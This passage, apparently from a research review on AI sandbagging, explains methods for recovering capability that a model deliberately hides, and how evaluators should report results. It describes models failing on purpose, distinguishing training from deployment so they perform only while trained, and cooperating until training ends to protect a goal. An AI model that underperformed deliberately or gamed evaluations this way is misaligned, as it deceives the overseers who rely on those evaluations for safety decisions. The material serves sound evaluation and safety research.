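| Reinforcement learning alone | Almost none in mathematics, and failed nearly everywhere |
| Copying a weak supervisor, then reinforcement learning | 88–99% |

Reinforcement learning alone failed in two ways. When the weak supervisor graded the answers, the model learned to write convincing wrong answers, so its reward rose but its accuracy did not. When the team used only the ten verified answers for grading, the model almost never produced a correct answer.

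Suppose a model that is holding back answers correctly once in 1,000 attempts, and it makes eight attempts at each problem during reinforcement learning. On more than 99% of the problems, all eight answers are wrong and earn the same reward, so there is nothing to strengthen. If training the model to copy examples first raises its success rate to one in five, about 83% of the problems will have at least one correct answer, which reinforcement learning can then strengthen. The examples can contain many mistakes, because they only have to break the model's habit of failing.

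All this depends on the model being unable to tell training from use. If it can, it can answer correctly during training, which leaves training nothing to correct, and hold back again afterwards. When the researchers gave their model clues about which situation it was in, recovery with the weakest supervisor fell from 88% to 36% in mathematics and from 99% to 60% in science. In some runs, copying reduced the sandbagging, but reinforcement learning then partly brought it back because the model learned to succeed only in training.

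A developer should therefore use the same background instructions, question format and tools in both settings. If correct answers are available, the evaluator should also look at the scores from the training sessions. A model that answers well in training has shown what it can do, even if it later fails the same kind of question.

### Hidden ability that researchers put there

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models that researchers told or trained to fail, because models that reliably hide bad behaviour of their own accord are hard to find, as the search by Haroen and colleagues showed. The methods may work differently on a model that chose to hold back.

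A model with its own motive to underperform might be easier to catch than Cedar. Cedar was trained to fail in certain conditions, so it didn't need to reason about failing. A model with a motive would have to decide when to fail, on which questions and by how much, and it might write some of that reasoning down. But it might adapt to the evaluator's checks. One training example was enough to break the habit in Cedar and Oak, but a model protecting a goal could cooperate just until the training ended.

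Le and colleagues compared models that held back because of an instruction, ordinary training on examples, or reinforcement learning. They found a direction that restored the hidden ability in each group, but the directions were different, and one that worked on trained models did not work on instructed ones. A detector built from model organisms could miss a model that developed the behaviour on its own, because that model might have yet another direction.

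Their reinforcement learning experiment is closer to the real worry than a password is. They rewarded a small model for wrong answers whenever the prompt suggested an evaluation, and varied the wording so that the model had to recognise the situation instead of a fixed phrase. Its accuracy was 85% normally and 4% when a new phrase suggested a test. An edit to its internal state recovered 99% of the difference, so the method doesn't need a fixed password to work. But they still rewarded the model directly for failing, which training would not normally do.

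Model organisms are better evidence that a method can fail than that it will succeed. Cedar alone is enough to prove that a model can hide ability from a skilled team with 160 person-hours, but it doesn't show how likely such a model is to arise by accident. Restoring ability in Cedar and Oak with one example is much weaker evidence that the method will work on other models, partly because both came from Llama-3.3-70B.

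### Reporting what remains unknown

Suppose the biology score rises from 40 to 52 with the best prompt and to 68 after training on ten correct answers. The previous version, trained the same way, goes from 55 to 63. The evaluator can report that the new model can score at least 68, which is above the limit of 60, so the developer should apply the safeguards. The new model's gain of 28 points, compared with 8 for the previous version, is a reason to investigate further, but it doesn't prove that the model held back.

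If the score instead stays at 40 through every check, the evaluator should report which checks he ran and which he could not, not that the model lacks the ability. How reassuring the result is depends on what share of sandbagging models the checks would catch. Suppose he initially put the chance that the model was holding back at 5%. If the checks catch 80% of such models and never flag an honest one, that chance falls to about 1%. If they catch only 30%, it falls to about 3.6%. Nobody has measured how often the checks catch models that choose to hold back.
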